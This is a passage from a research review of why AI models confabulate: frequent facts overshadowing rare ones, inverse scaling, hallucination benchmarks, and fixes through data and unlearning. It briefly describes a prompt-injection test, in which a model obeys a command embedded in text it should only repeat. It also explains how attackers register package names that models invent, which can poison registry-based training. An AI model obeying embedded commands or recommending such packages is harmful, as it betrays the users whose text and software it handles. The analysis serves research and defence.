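R is the rate at which a model wrongly gives the frequent answer to questions about the rarer fact, divided by its recall of the frequent fact. If a model gives the frequent answer to 80% of the questions where it is correct and to 40% of those where the rarer answer is correct, R is 0.5. When R is 1, the distinguishing words make no difference to how often the model gives the frequent answer.

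Zhang and colleagues tested three influences on R:

- *Relative popularity* is the number of training statements of the frequent fact divided by the number for the rarer one.
- *Relative length* is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. They count "A famous singer in North Korea is" as seven tokens, of which "singer" is one, so the relative length is 7. (A model completed this prompt with "Kim Jong Un".)
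- *Model size* is the number of adjustable weights.

To control these quantities, the researchers trained models from scratch on invented sentences made of randomly chosen tokens. They varied popularity from 2:1 to 100:1, length from 1:1 to 100:1 and size from 160 million to 13 billion weights, changing one at a time. In each case R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity. For relative popularity P:

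R = α log(P / P₀)

α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data, and the formulas for length and size have the same form. Doubling the popularity ratio adds the same amount to R whether it goes from 5 to 10 or from 50 to 100. The line must eventually flatten, because a model that completely ignores the distinguishing words has an R of 1.

The researchers then used these lines to predict R for models they trained further on invented facts in English, covering places, dates, gender, negation, logic and arithmetic. In one set of statements, five events had the answer "Dubai" and one had "Istanbul". The predictions missed by an average of 8.0% of the measured R, so a typical prediction for a measured R of 0.50 would be 0.46 or 0.54.

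The popularity result supports the association view. In the English data, the rarer fact appeared in one statement at every ratio, so the model always had the same opportunity to learn it, yet adding statements of the frequent fact was enough to increase errors. Zhang and colleagues also argue that frequent facts can overshadow others that aren't rare, but facts stated only once can't be used to test this.

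The researchers looked for the same effect in ordinary training data by asking OLMo-7B to name outstanding female AI scientists. Its list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 relevant mentions of men in Dolma, the model's training data, and none of women, so the model might have had no women to name. But it also named Fei-Fei Li, which suggests the count missed some documents.

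### Why the size result is less certain

R counts only the errors in which the model gives the frequent answer, then divides by recall of the frequent fact, so it doesn't measure how often a model is wrong. The invented figures below show why this matters when comparing models of different sizes.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of the frequent fact | 60% | 90% |
| Rarer question: right answer | 20% | 40% |
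| Rarer question: frequent answer | 30% | 54% |
| Rarer question: another wrong answer | 50% | 6% |
| R | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The larger model answers twice as many of the rarer questions correctly, yet its R is higher because it makes far fewer miscellaneous errors. Overshadowing, where the frequent answer displaces the rarer one, happens almost twice as often in the larger model, but R rises by only a fifth because it is divided by recall.

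The training set is also very small for models of this size. Zhang and colleagues report 19.6 million tokens of synthetic text in one place and 1.96 million in another. Even at the higher figure, the largest model had more than 600 weights for every token, whereas working language models usually train on many tokens per weight.

Developers normally increase the data along with the model, which could change the result. If all the data grew tenfold, a popularity ratio of 5:1 would stay the same, but the rarer fact would appear ten times instead of once. The popularity formula predicts no improvement, but on the guessing view, the model would be much more likely to learn the fact and stop making the error. The experiment didn't test this, because it kept the data fixed while the models grew.

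The models also came from several families, including Pythia, Phi, Mistral and Llama, so they differed in more than size. The appendix describes Llama-2-7B's training on the synthetic data as fine-tuning, so some of the models may not have been trained from scratch.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress information more efficiently and lose the distinctions that separate rare facts from frequent ones. Their mathematical argument doesn't establish this because it doesn't cover model size. It gives an upper limit on a model's errors about the frequent fact, and that limit falls as popularity and relative length increase.

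### Familiar phrases and larger models

The Inverse Scaling Prize, an earlier contest, invited people to find tasks on which larger models do worse. Its evidence doesn't depend on keeping the data fixed, because *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) defines a larger model as one trained with more computation, whether it has more weights, more data or both. Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes.

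Four of the winning tasks pit a strong expectation from training against instructions in the prompt:

- *Memo Trap* asks for a familiar quotation with a new ending, such as a version of "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" that ends in "heavy".
- *Redefine* gives a symbol a new meaning, such as π = 462, and asks for its first digit.
- *Resisting Correction* asks the model to repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes.
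- *Prompt Injection* asks the model to repeat or capitalise a sentence without obeying a command inside it.

People agreed with the expected answers on every example checked. Most families of models got steadily worse at Memo Trap as they grew. GPT-4 scored below chance on it and below every GPT-3 model, although it was nearly perfect on another winning task, a logic test that many large models had failed. On Resisting Correction, performance declined more steeply in some models with extra training to follow instructions.

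Missing facts can't explain these errors, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. Memo Trap is the task most closely related to co-occurrence, since the usual ending has followed the same words many times in training. But the scoring compares only the next word, and a model that begins with "fonder" might still have reached "heavy" later. Prompt Injection has less to do with co-occurrence, because models can fail it by becoming better at following commands.

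The decline didn't always continue in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had 540 billion weights and used about five times the training computation of any model in the original contest. On six of the eleven tasks, performance fell and then rose again as the models grew. Memo Trap and Resisting Correction were among the six, but the recovery on Memo Trap was slight and left the largest model below chance. Performance on Redefine and Prompt Injection still got worse with size.

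Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier one, such as completing the familiar quotation. In their explanation, which they didn't test, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and the largest can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. Putting one solved example in the prompt stopped the decline on Redefine and produced a recovery on Prompt Injection, so part of the difficulty may have been recognising which task to do.

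These models are several generations old, so we can't infer from these trends how current models behave. The trends do show that a pattern in small models may reverse in larger ones, which is a reason not to extrapolate the overshadowing trend far beyond 13 billion weights. Studies of factual associations generally found that errors persisted in larger models. Kang and Choi's larger models still had trouble with facts whose subject and object rarely appeared together, and Wang and colleagues concluded from their surname experiment that larger models remained vulnerable.

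### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

To measure whether total errors are falling, a test has to distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It has 6,000 difficult questions with short answers, on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades each response as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a).

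accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, so a model can have a high rate and still make few errors overall.

The table shows published scores converted into shares of all questions. The 2026 results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and all figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded.

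| Model and test version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

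Models' knowledge has improved quickly. The best accuracy was 39% in November 2025. GPT-5.5 led an earlier 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis with 57%, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 68% by the autumn. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the questions in the latest version of the test, removing those that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, so comparing scores across the two versions probably understates the improvement.

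Wrong answers have not fallen as consistently. Claude Fable 5.1 had by far the highest accuracy in the table but gave about as many wrong answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, because it attempted nearly every question. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers.

Comparing a model with its predecessor shows the same trade-off. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. By contrast, OpenAI's hallucination rate, a different measure, fell from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, its latest generation, according to company figures reported by The Next Web (2026).

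*SimpleQA Verified*, a corrected set of 1,000 short factual questions, also allows models to abstain. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report a best score of 55.6 out of 100, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This F1 score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted questions, so by itself it doesn't show how many answers were wrong.

Progress also depends on the task. When writing code, the models Churilov tested in 2026 invented packages about as often as the commercial models Spracklen and colleagues tested in 2024, though the two studies are only loosely comparable.

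These tests don't record whether a wrong answer was more strongly associated with the question than the right one. They can therefore show how the total error rate is changing in the newest models, but not how the share of such errors is changing. They also provide limited evidence about confidence, because they count a wrong answer as confident if the model gave it despite the instruction to abstain, even if the model assigned it a low probability.

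### Size and the willingness to guess

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so the clearest comparisons involve models with downloadable weights. In 2025, Artificial Analysis found that larger models tended to be more accurate but not always more reliable. Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, because it guessed less.

*Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post on arrowtsx.dev that quotes the same test, gives hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion. On another 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate was 1%, for the very small MiniCPM5-1B. A rate this low means that the model almost never gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a right one, not that it knew much.

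These results fit the guessing view better than a law that errors rise with size. Size seems to affect mainly which facts a model has learned, while how often it answers without having learned the relevant fact varies widely between developers and probably depends on post-training. The results don't contradict the overshadowing result, which concerns only errors that replace a rare fact with a frequent one. A model could get better at abstaining and still make such errors when it is confident in the wrong answer.

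### What reasoning changes

Writing out intermediate steps can help a model use a detail that a familiar phrase would otherwise override. A worked example with reasoning steps improved performance on Memo Trap in PaLM models with at least 8 billion weights. On Redefine, it added only about 6 points beyond an example without the steps, and only in the largest model.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-2-7B, an older and much smaller model. The table gives the percentage of right answers on altered proverbs from Memo Trap and on questions about when events happened.

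| Method | Proverbs | Time of events |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 28.8% | 41.4% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30.1% | 40.4% |
| Most consistent of several answers | 27.6% | 40.2% |
| Reducing the influence of the familiar words | 41.9% | 65.0% |

Choosing the most consistent answer didn't help, as one would expect if the same association misled the model in most samples. The last method, which the researchers call CoDA, removes words from the prompt to find one that the model has been neglecting. It then favours answers that become more likely when that word is present:

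score = log P(answer | full prompt) − log P(answer | prompt without the word)

The method adds no information and doesn't retrain the model, so its gains suggest that Llama could have produced many of the right answers but more familiar ones had displaced them. More than half of the altered proverbs still came out wrong.

Reasoning helps recent models much more on some questions than on others. With greater reasoning effort, two models in Hu and colleagues' study avoided most of the errors they had made when comparing scientists. On AA-Omniscience, where most questions ask for a single fact, scores differ very little between the highest effort settings. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68% at maximum effort and 67% one level below, and GPT-5.5 scored 57% and 56% at its top two levels. These comparisons don't show how much lower either model would score without reasoning.

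Extra reasoning steps can help with a single fact if the model has stored it but can't immediately retrieve it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) argues that recall, rather than storage, is the main obstacle to factual accuracy. To separate the two, it tests whether a model can supply a fact given the surrounding source text, and whether it can answer a question about the same fact with minimal context. If a model passes the first test but fails the second, a better way to retrieve the fact may help more than further training on it. If it fails both, further reasoning is unlikely to help much, because the model probably hasn't stored the fact.

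Longer reasoning can also end in a confident error. The blog post on model size describes a Python question with an impossible requirement. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a faulty program after 7,700 tokens of reasoning, while GLM-5.2 identified the impossible requirement after about 800. This is only one question, but it suggests that the amount of reasoning doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer is right.

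### What search changes

Search can supply a fact that the model never learned, so it doesn't have to guess. It can also correct an association if the model follows the retrieved text over what it learned in training. Older models often failed to do this. On NQ-Swap, a test where passages contradict what the model learned, Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer only 8.5% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 19.2%, and CoDA to 26.8%.

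Recent models seem much better at using supplied text, since errors nearly disappeared when Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt. Those profiles were relevant and correct, which is close to the best case for search. A real search may return the wrong page, and irrelevant documentation could badly mislead GPT-4o on CloudAPIBench.

The model also has to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP", which in AI software usually stands for Model Context Protocol. A model that expands it to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing, and the results may contain nothing that corrects the mistake.

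## What follows for choosing training data

Search and longer reasoning leave a model's learned associations in place, but developers can change the data that produced them. The association view suggests weakening misleading pairings, while the guessing view suggests giving the model more chances to learn rare facts. Researchers have tried both, mostly on small or old models. They usually *fine-tune* a finished model (train it further on a smaller dataset) because training a new one is expensive.

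### Dropping the most strongly associated facts

Kang and Choi tried the most direct remedy on GPT-J. They scored each fine-tuning fact by the share of Pile documents mentioning its subject that also contained the right answer, then dropped the 10%, 30% or 50% of facts with the highest scores and trained the model on the rest. They made the cuts separately for each relation to avoid discarding nearly every fact of one type. As a control, they dropped the same number of facts at random.

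With half of the facts removed, the model trained on the filtered set recalled more of the original set's rare facts than the control did, and fewer of the frequent ones. Much of this difference arose because the filtered set still contained most of the rare facts, while the control had lost about half of them at random. Comparing cuts of different sizes is more informative, because the rarest facts stay in the training set whether the cut is 10% or 50%. Larger cuts improved recall of rare facts only marginally and clearly harmed recall of frequent ones, so the frequent facts in the fine-tuning set probably did little to displace the rare ones.

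The filtered model did no better than the control on facts outside the fine-tuning set. This is unsurprising, because learning where one person was born doesn't reveal where someone else was. The experiment also left in place everything GPT-J had learned from the Pile, so it provides little evidence about what would happen if developers rebalanced the original training data.

### Evening out pairs of objects in captions

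Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, edited captions instead of deleting them. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the captioning model a list of the objects in the photograph as well as the usual visual features. The list comes from human labels during training and from an object detector during testing.
2. Remove adjectives from the caption, so that "a small black cat" becomes "a cat".
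3. Replace one object in both the caption and the list. A person playing with a dog becomes a fork playing with a dog, but the photograph stays the same.
4. Choose at random between the original caption and the edited one each time the model trains on an example.

The researchers compared three ways of choosing the new object. The simplest gave all 80 kinds of object an equal chance. Another favoured objects that rarely appeared with the one left in the caption. The most successful did the same but updated the counts after every swap, so that it didn't overuse a rare pair. The table gives that method's results for two captioning models, UpDown and AoA. CIDEr measures similarity to human captions.

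| Training | UpDown: faulty captions | UpDown: CIDEr | AoA: faulty captions | AoA: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1% | 108.4 | 9.1% | 111.0 |
| With object list | 6.4% | 112.7 | 7.1% | 110.0 |
| With object list and swaps | 5.9% | 110.7 | 6.2% | 111.3 |

Most of the improvement came from the object list, which gives the model better information about the photograph. On a test set of 5,000 images, the list reduced the number of faulty captions from UpDown by about 185, and the swaps reduced it by about 25 more. The swaps helped more when the lists were perfect, lowering AoA's rate of faulty captions from 4.4% to 2.7%.

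Even this smaller gain may not come from weaker associations. When the caption and the list contain "fork" but the photograph shows a person, only the list predicts the right word, so the model learns from the swaps to copy from the list. Biten and colleagues found evidence of this when they removed the visual features during testing. UpDown then wrote faulty captions for 35.8% of images when trained without swaps and 20.2% when trained with them.

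Editing captions can also create new associations. When the researchers left the adjectives in, the best swapping method gave a rate of 6.5%, slightly worse than no swapping. They suspect that phrases such as "cute little broccoli" taught the model to connect adjectives with the wrong objects.

### Rebalancing a larger image collection

In *From Head to Tail*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2025) applied rebalancing to LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model. They counted the words, objects, pairs of objects and types of question in the 665,000 examples from which the model had learned to answer questions about images. The rarest 93% of object pairs accounted for only 25% of the examples.

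The researchers first removed some of the examples that contained mostly common items, which left 581,000 examples. To restore the dataset to its original size, they generated new versions of images with rare items, keeping the same objects but changing the style, and wrote conversations to go with them.

The average score across general benchmarks rose by 2.28 points. This probably overstates the gain, because the paper gives two baselines for one benchmark, SEED-Bench-2, and using the higher one would reduce the average gain to about 1.4 points. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a particular object is in an image, the score was 87.2 before rebalancing, 87.2 after the thinning and 87.4 after adding the new images. Balancing the data did very little to reduce the error most closely related to co-occurrence.

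Song and colleagues balanced four properties of the data at once, so their main result doesn't isolate the effect of pairs. Qu and Xie changed pairs more directly by training CLIP on edited photographs, but most of the benefit was limited to photographs edited in the same way.

### Changing how text presents a fact

Text can also teach a fact by implying it instead of stating it. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented 20 countries, each with a capital city famous for an animal. One set of training texts stated these facts directly, in ten different wordings, and the other only implied them. To use real places as an example, an indirect text might assign different colours to London, Paris and Rome, with green for Paris, and then say that the capital of France is green.

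The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma models on either the direct statements or the indirect texts. They compared the probability of a capital's name after "The capital city of [country] is" and after "The capital city of [country] is not". Models trained on the direct statements gave the name almost the same probability in both cases, as if they had learned only that the country and the city go together. In models trained on the indirect texts, the probability changed when "not" was added.

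The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on questions about the invented facts.

| Type of question | After direct statements | After indirect texts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Reversed, such as which city is famous for lions | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparison, such as which city's animal runs faster | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Combination of two facts | 38.8% | 92.5% |

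A larger model didn't solve the problem. After training on direct statements, Llama 3 70B scored only 35.0% on questions that combined two facts. Indirect texts also helped with real facts recently added to Wikipedia, raising the 8B model's score from 61.3% to 74.6% on questions that combined facts.

The country and its capital still appear together in every indirect text, although Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the absence of co-occurrence. If the other cities vary at random, the capital shares more texts with its country than any other city does. The more important difference may be that the model has to connect the country to the city through the colour to predict the end of an indirect text.

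To find out where the models had stored what they learned, Zhang and colleagues returned the weights to their earlier values, a few layers at a time, and checked which abilities disappeared. In models trained on direct statements, answers to simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, and multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third of the layers. In models trained on indirect texts, both depended on the lowest third. The researchers conclude that the middle layers hold most of the co-occurrence statistics, while the lowest layers hold facts in a form that the model can reason with.

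Once a model can predict the direct statements from co-occurrence alone, its loss can barely fall further, and it stops learning. To improve learning from ordinary text, the researchers therefore trained the model on these statements, reset the upper two thirds of its layers, and trained it on the same statements again. Llama 3 8B improved from 58.2% to 71.3% on multiple-choice questions and from 38.8% to 51.2% on questions that combine two facts. When the training text was Wikipedia articles, the gain on the combined questions was only about 2 points.

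Training only the lowest third of the layers from the start didn't help, apparently because the model then learned the co-occurrence statistics in those layers. So developers can't keep these statistics out just by restricting which layers they train.

*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) addresses a related side effect, in which a model that learns a new text becomes more likely to produce its words in other contexts. The paper reports that discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes reduced this effect by about 70% in Gemma-2b, while the model still retained the text. Rewording the training text was less effective than the best method of adding to it.

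These experiments show that a model can learn a fact well enough to answer a simple question but not well enough to use it elsewhere. They don't test whether indirect texts reduce confabulation when a wrong answer is more frequent than the correct one. Rewriting ordinary documents in this form would also be a large task and would probably require another language model, which could introduce errors.

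### Repeating facts or removing duplicates

Developers usually remove duplicate documents from training data, partly to stop the model memorising examples. Miao and Kearns question whether this is always wise, because the singleton-fact bound links hallucination to facts that appear only once, and removing duplicates can create such facts. If someone's birthday appears only in two identical documents, deleting one leaves the birthday stated only once. Deduplication would normally keep both documents if they were worded differently.

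Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older models on invented biographies. In one experiment, where 28% of the facts were singletons, they trained T5-Small as usual for two thirds of the time, then repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times. The rate of false statements in the biographies it wrote fell by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept improving slowly.

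The benefit was much smaller in two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repeating examples early in training reduced their hallucination by 8% to 10%, but repeating examples late increased it. Doing both brought no benefit in any model.

Miao and Kearns think repetition makes a model more likely to write statements it has learned well and less likely to write uncertain ones. This could lower the error rate without teaching the model anything else. Suppose, for example, repeated facts make up 20% of a model's output and are always right, while half of everything else is wrong. The error rate is 40%. If further repetition raises the share of repeated facts to 52%, it falls to 24%. But someone who asks about a fact outside the repeated set is no more likely to get a right answer.

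The researchers warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often, and that too much repetition could harm its ability to learn general rules. They suspect that repeating singletons would work better than repeating random examples, but they haven't tested this. Both views give reasons to expect it, since more repetition gives the model a better chance of learning the fact and reduces the advantage of a more frequent rival. Singleton facts are hard to find in a huge collection of text, and hard to verify because no second document confirms them.

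Varying the wording of a repeated fact would avoid identical copies, but variety alone may not be enough. Llama 3 was trained on ten wordings of each direct statement and still couldn't combine the facts reliably.

### Unlearning invented package names

Checking facts is much easier for software packages, because a registry lists every valid name. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, used the Python registry, PyPI, to make two DeepSeek coding models *unlearn* invented names, meaning that further training made those names less likely. The procedure repeats four steps:

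1. The model writes code for a set of tasks and lists the packages that the code needs.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of the registry.
3. Training makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to what the model would have written before.
4. When a task no longer produces invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it and the process continues.

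The researchers also tested the two parts of the training separately.

| Training | Invented packages, 7B model | Invented packages, 16B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 27.8% |
| Strengthen real names only | 12.1% | 24.1% |
| Weaken invented names only | 12.4% | 7.1% |
| Both | 2.6% | 6.1% |

The earlier fine-tuning attempt, in 2024, halved a model's score on a programming test. This time, the average score on such tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6% for the smaller model and fell from 77.4% to 73.2% for the larger one.

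Training strengthened only real names that the model had already produced, so it didn't supply any missing ones. In the separate tests, weakening the invented names was enough to remove most of the larger model's errors. This suggests that invented names had been displacing real ones that the model could produce. As with PackMonitor, though, some of the replacements may be real packages that don't suit the task.

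Spracklen and colleagues also tested only on rewordings of the training tasks, two for each of the 20, so the results show that the training works for new wording but not that it works for new problems. Training changed the smaller model's output on general instructions too, so the effect was less confined to packages than the coding scores suggest. The KL divergence, which measures the change in the model's probabilities and is zero if nothing has changed, was 1.42 for questions about packages, 0.99 for general instructions and 0.08 for code.

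The same approach can work for captions if researchers have reliable labels for the objects in each image. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), not to be confused with the similarly titled 2023 study, uses 12,000 captions that name absent objects to make LLaVA-1.5 unlearn those objects. It also trains the model on 36,000 other examples of reasoning about images.

### False entries in the registry

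Using a registry to check whether names are real creates a new weakness. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developers save their copy of the registry, the program will treat the name as real, and training will make the model recommend it more often.

Churilov found that 25 of the 2,282 names the 2026 models had invented (about 1%) were in a registry within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages had contained malware. The purpose of most of the others is unknown, because researchers and defenders also reserve such names. Churilov had accidentally published an earlier, longer version of the list of names that all five models invented. Only one of the 104 names left after corrections was registered, but the comparison with unpublished names was too small to rule out a moderate effect of publication.

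A rate of 1% may understate the danger, since an attacker would choose names that models invent often. Models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages the registries had already removed because of malware. For 13 of these, the JavaScript registry, npm, had replaced the package with a harmless placeholder, so the name would still pass a simple lookup.

An older copy of the registry would exclude recent attacks, but also new packages. When Churilov checked 2,464 supposedly invented names against the live registries, 161 belonged to packages that had existed before the models named them. A model trained with an outdated list would learn to avoid such packages. Spracklen and colleagues recommend checking the saved copy for malicious entries before training.

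Checking names against the registry while the model is in use is simpler than retraining the model, and *Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes it as the defence that needs the fewest resources. However, every check requires access to the registry. Unlearning also protects people who use the model without a checker. Neither method catches a malicious package that is already in the registry.

### Why developers can't balance every pairing

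The main objection to rebalancing is that most associations are useful. Forks often lie beside plates, and surnames offer clues to birthplaces. Removing the surname pattern in the earlier birthplace example would produce ten times as many wrong guesses, though they would be easier to detect.

The number of pairs is another problem. The 80 kinds of object in MSCOCO form 3,160 pairs, which researchers can count and adjust. The 21,718 common words in Qu and Xie's captions form about 236 million pairs. Names of people and places would add far more, and most of those pairs are too rare to measure reliably.

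Each document also contains many pairings, so deleting it to reduce one pairing removes the others too. In Kang and Choi's hypothetical case of Canada's capital, deleting Toronto documents until their count matched Ottawa's would remove 227 of the 246, along with the other information in them. In Kandpal and colleagues' retraining experiment, deleting the documents relevant to a few hundred trivia questions removed about 30% of the training data.

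Adding text about Ottawa would preserve those facts. Toronto and Ottawa wouldn't have to appear equally often with Canada, because the model needs to learn which city is the capital. Text that distinguishes the two cities should therefore help more than text that merely mentions Ottawa, although nobody has tested this on a full training set.

Developers can also focus on areas where a plausible guess has little value. An almost correct package name is useless or dangerous, and Biten and colleagues cite research in which visually impaired people preferred an accurate caption to a more complete one. Where associations are often right, developers can leave them in place and teach the model to abstain. However, strong surname patterns made models decline questions they could have answered.

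| Remedy | Evidence | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop strongly associated facts from fine-tuning | Better recall of rare facts in the original set, no gain on unseen facts | Worse recall of frequent facts |
| Swap objects in captions | 0.5 to 0.9 points fewer faulty captions, beyond the gain from object lists | False captions and new associations |
| Thin out common images and generate rare ones | Higher general scores, almost no change on POPE | Generating images and conversations |
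| Imply facts instead of stating them | Large gains in using newly learned facts, no direct test on confabulation | Rewriting the training text |
| Reset the upper layers and retrain | Smaller gains of the same kind | A second round of training |
| Repeat some examples | About 40% less hallucination in T5-Small, 8% to 10% less in GPT-2 models | Overuse of repeated facts, and more hallucination if the timing is wrong |
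| Unlearn invented packages | A fall from 21.2% to 2.6% in one model and from 27.8% to 6.1% in another, on reworded tasks | A trustworthy registry, changes to other output and some loss of coding ability in the larger model |

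## What follows for designing evaluations

Test questions usually have the same skew as training data. Most photographs of kitchens show a sink, so a model that recognises a kitchen can report a sink without detecting one, and usually be right. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on the image or on the association.

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, replaced the images in a multiple-choice test with random noise. Models still averaged more than 95% on commonsense questions about ordinary scenes, but did much worse on questions about what was odd in strange scenes, such as burning ice. With the real images, GPT-4.1 answered all six questions correctly for 86% of the ordinary images and 60% of the strange ones. People scored 96% on the strange images, so the pictures were clear enough to answer the questions.

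POPE, the standard test for whether models report absent objects, has a similar weakness. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, blacked out the object in question, and seven models still reported it as present 67% to 94% of the time. The black patch kept the object's outline, which may have revealed what it was. When the researchers replaced the object with an unrelated one, six models still answered "yes" to 27–63% of the questions. Without any image, accuracy fell to near chance. The question alone is therefore not enough to predict the answer, but the rest of the scene often seems to be.

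### Asking about absent objects

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, designed POPE to include questions that would mislead a model that relies on which objects usually appear together. It has six yes-or-no questions about each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The researchers chose the absent objects at random, by how common they are in the collection, or by how often they appear with the objects in the photograph.

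The table shows how often two models of the time wrongly answered "yes" about absent objects, calculated from their published accuracy and recall.

| How the researchers chose absent objects | InstructBLIP: overall accuracy | InstructBLIP: wrong "yes" | MiniGPT-4: wrong "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 88.7% | 16% | 27% |
| By popularity | 81.4% | 31% | 46% |
| By co-occurrence | 74.4% | 45% | 50% |

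Popularity alone accounts for much of the increase. Only the increase from the second row to the third is relevant to co-occurrence, and it is 13 points for InstructBLIP and 4 for MiniGPT-4. Even that isn't a clean measure, because raw co-occurrence counts favour common objects. Ranking absent objects by PMI would largely avoid this problem.

Three other models, including LLaVA, answered "yes" at least 95% of the time in every version, so their accuracy stayed near 50% and couldn't reveal any effect of association. Their behaviour also undermines Li and colleagues' argument that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. A model that always says "yes" has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 66.7 on this test, whatever the wording. The researchers based their argument on LLaVA's F1 score, which stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 when they reworded the question, while its CHAIR score ranged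 from 10.5 to 18.8 with different requests for a caption.

### Errors in the answer key

POPE takes its answers from the MSCOCO labels, which contain mistakes. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people check every question. Of the objects labelled as present, 9.3% were absent and 13.8% were debatable, such as a teddy bear labelled "bear".

Labels for absent objects were more accurate than labels for present ones, but their accuracy depended on how POPE had chosen the objects. Of the randomly chosen objects, 1.6% were actually present or debatable, compared with 9.5% of those chosen by co-occurrence. An object that usually appears in a type of scene is more likely to be present but missed by the original annotators, perhaps because it is half hidden. A model that correctly reports such an object is marked wrong, and its answer looks like an error caused by co-occurrence.

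InternVL2.5-26B, for example, wrongly said "yes" to 4% of the random questions and 24% of the co-occurrence questions under the original labels. With corrected labels, the figures were 7% and 21%, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 14. The model fell from first to tenth place among 17. *SpecLook* (2026), which tests a way to speed up vision-language systems, reports a larger effect. Of 234 quick answers that POPE counted as wrong, 137 were right under the corrected labels, 41 were removed as debatable, and 56 were still clear errors.

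Correcting the labels doesn't make POPE hard enough for newer models, many of which answer more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly. Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?*, looked for absent objects that would mislead them more. They compared three ways of choosing these objects from a collection with 365 kinds:

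- objects that often appear with something in the image
- objects similar to something in the image
- objects that CLIP, which matches images with text, rates as most likely to be in that particular image

InternVL3-8B, the newest model in the study, wrongly answered "yes" to about 16% of the first kind, 20% of the second and 24% of the third, as calculated from its published precision and recall. All six models did best on the first kind and worst on the third.

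This suggests that mistaking one thing for another now causes more of these errors than co-occurrence does. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Xie and colleagues used CLIP to measure similarity between object names, and CLIP's scores partly reflect which words appear together in captions. Choosing the objects CLIP scores as most likely also increases the risk of choosing ones that are present but unlabelled.

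A harder test paired real objects with false descriptions, such as a parked car described as moving. Precision was 9 to 24 points lower than on POPE's co-occurrence questions.

### Choosing images in which the usual partner is missing

Researchers can also choose the images instead of the questions. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *VALOR-EVAL*, counted which objects, attributes and relations appeared together in GQA, a large collection of labelled images. They then looked for images that contained one member of a common pair without the other. If keyboards usually appear with a mouse, a suitable image shows a keyboard with something unusual and no mouse. They labelled the finished test's 211 images by hand.

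The model being tested describes each image freely, and a language model compares the description with the image's labels. One score measures how much of the description is correct. Another measures how much of the image the description covers, because a model could otherwise avoid errors by naming only one obvious object. GPT-4V covered more of each image than other models of the time, but its correctness score was relatively low.

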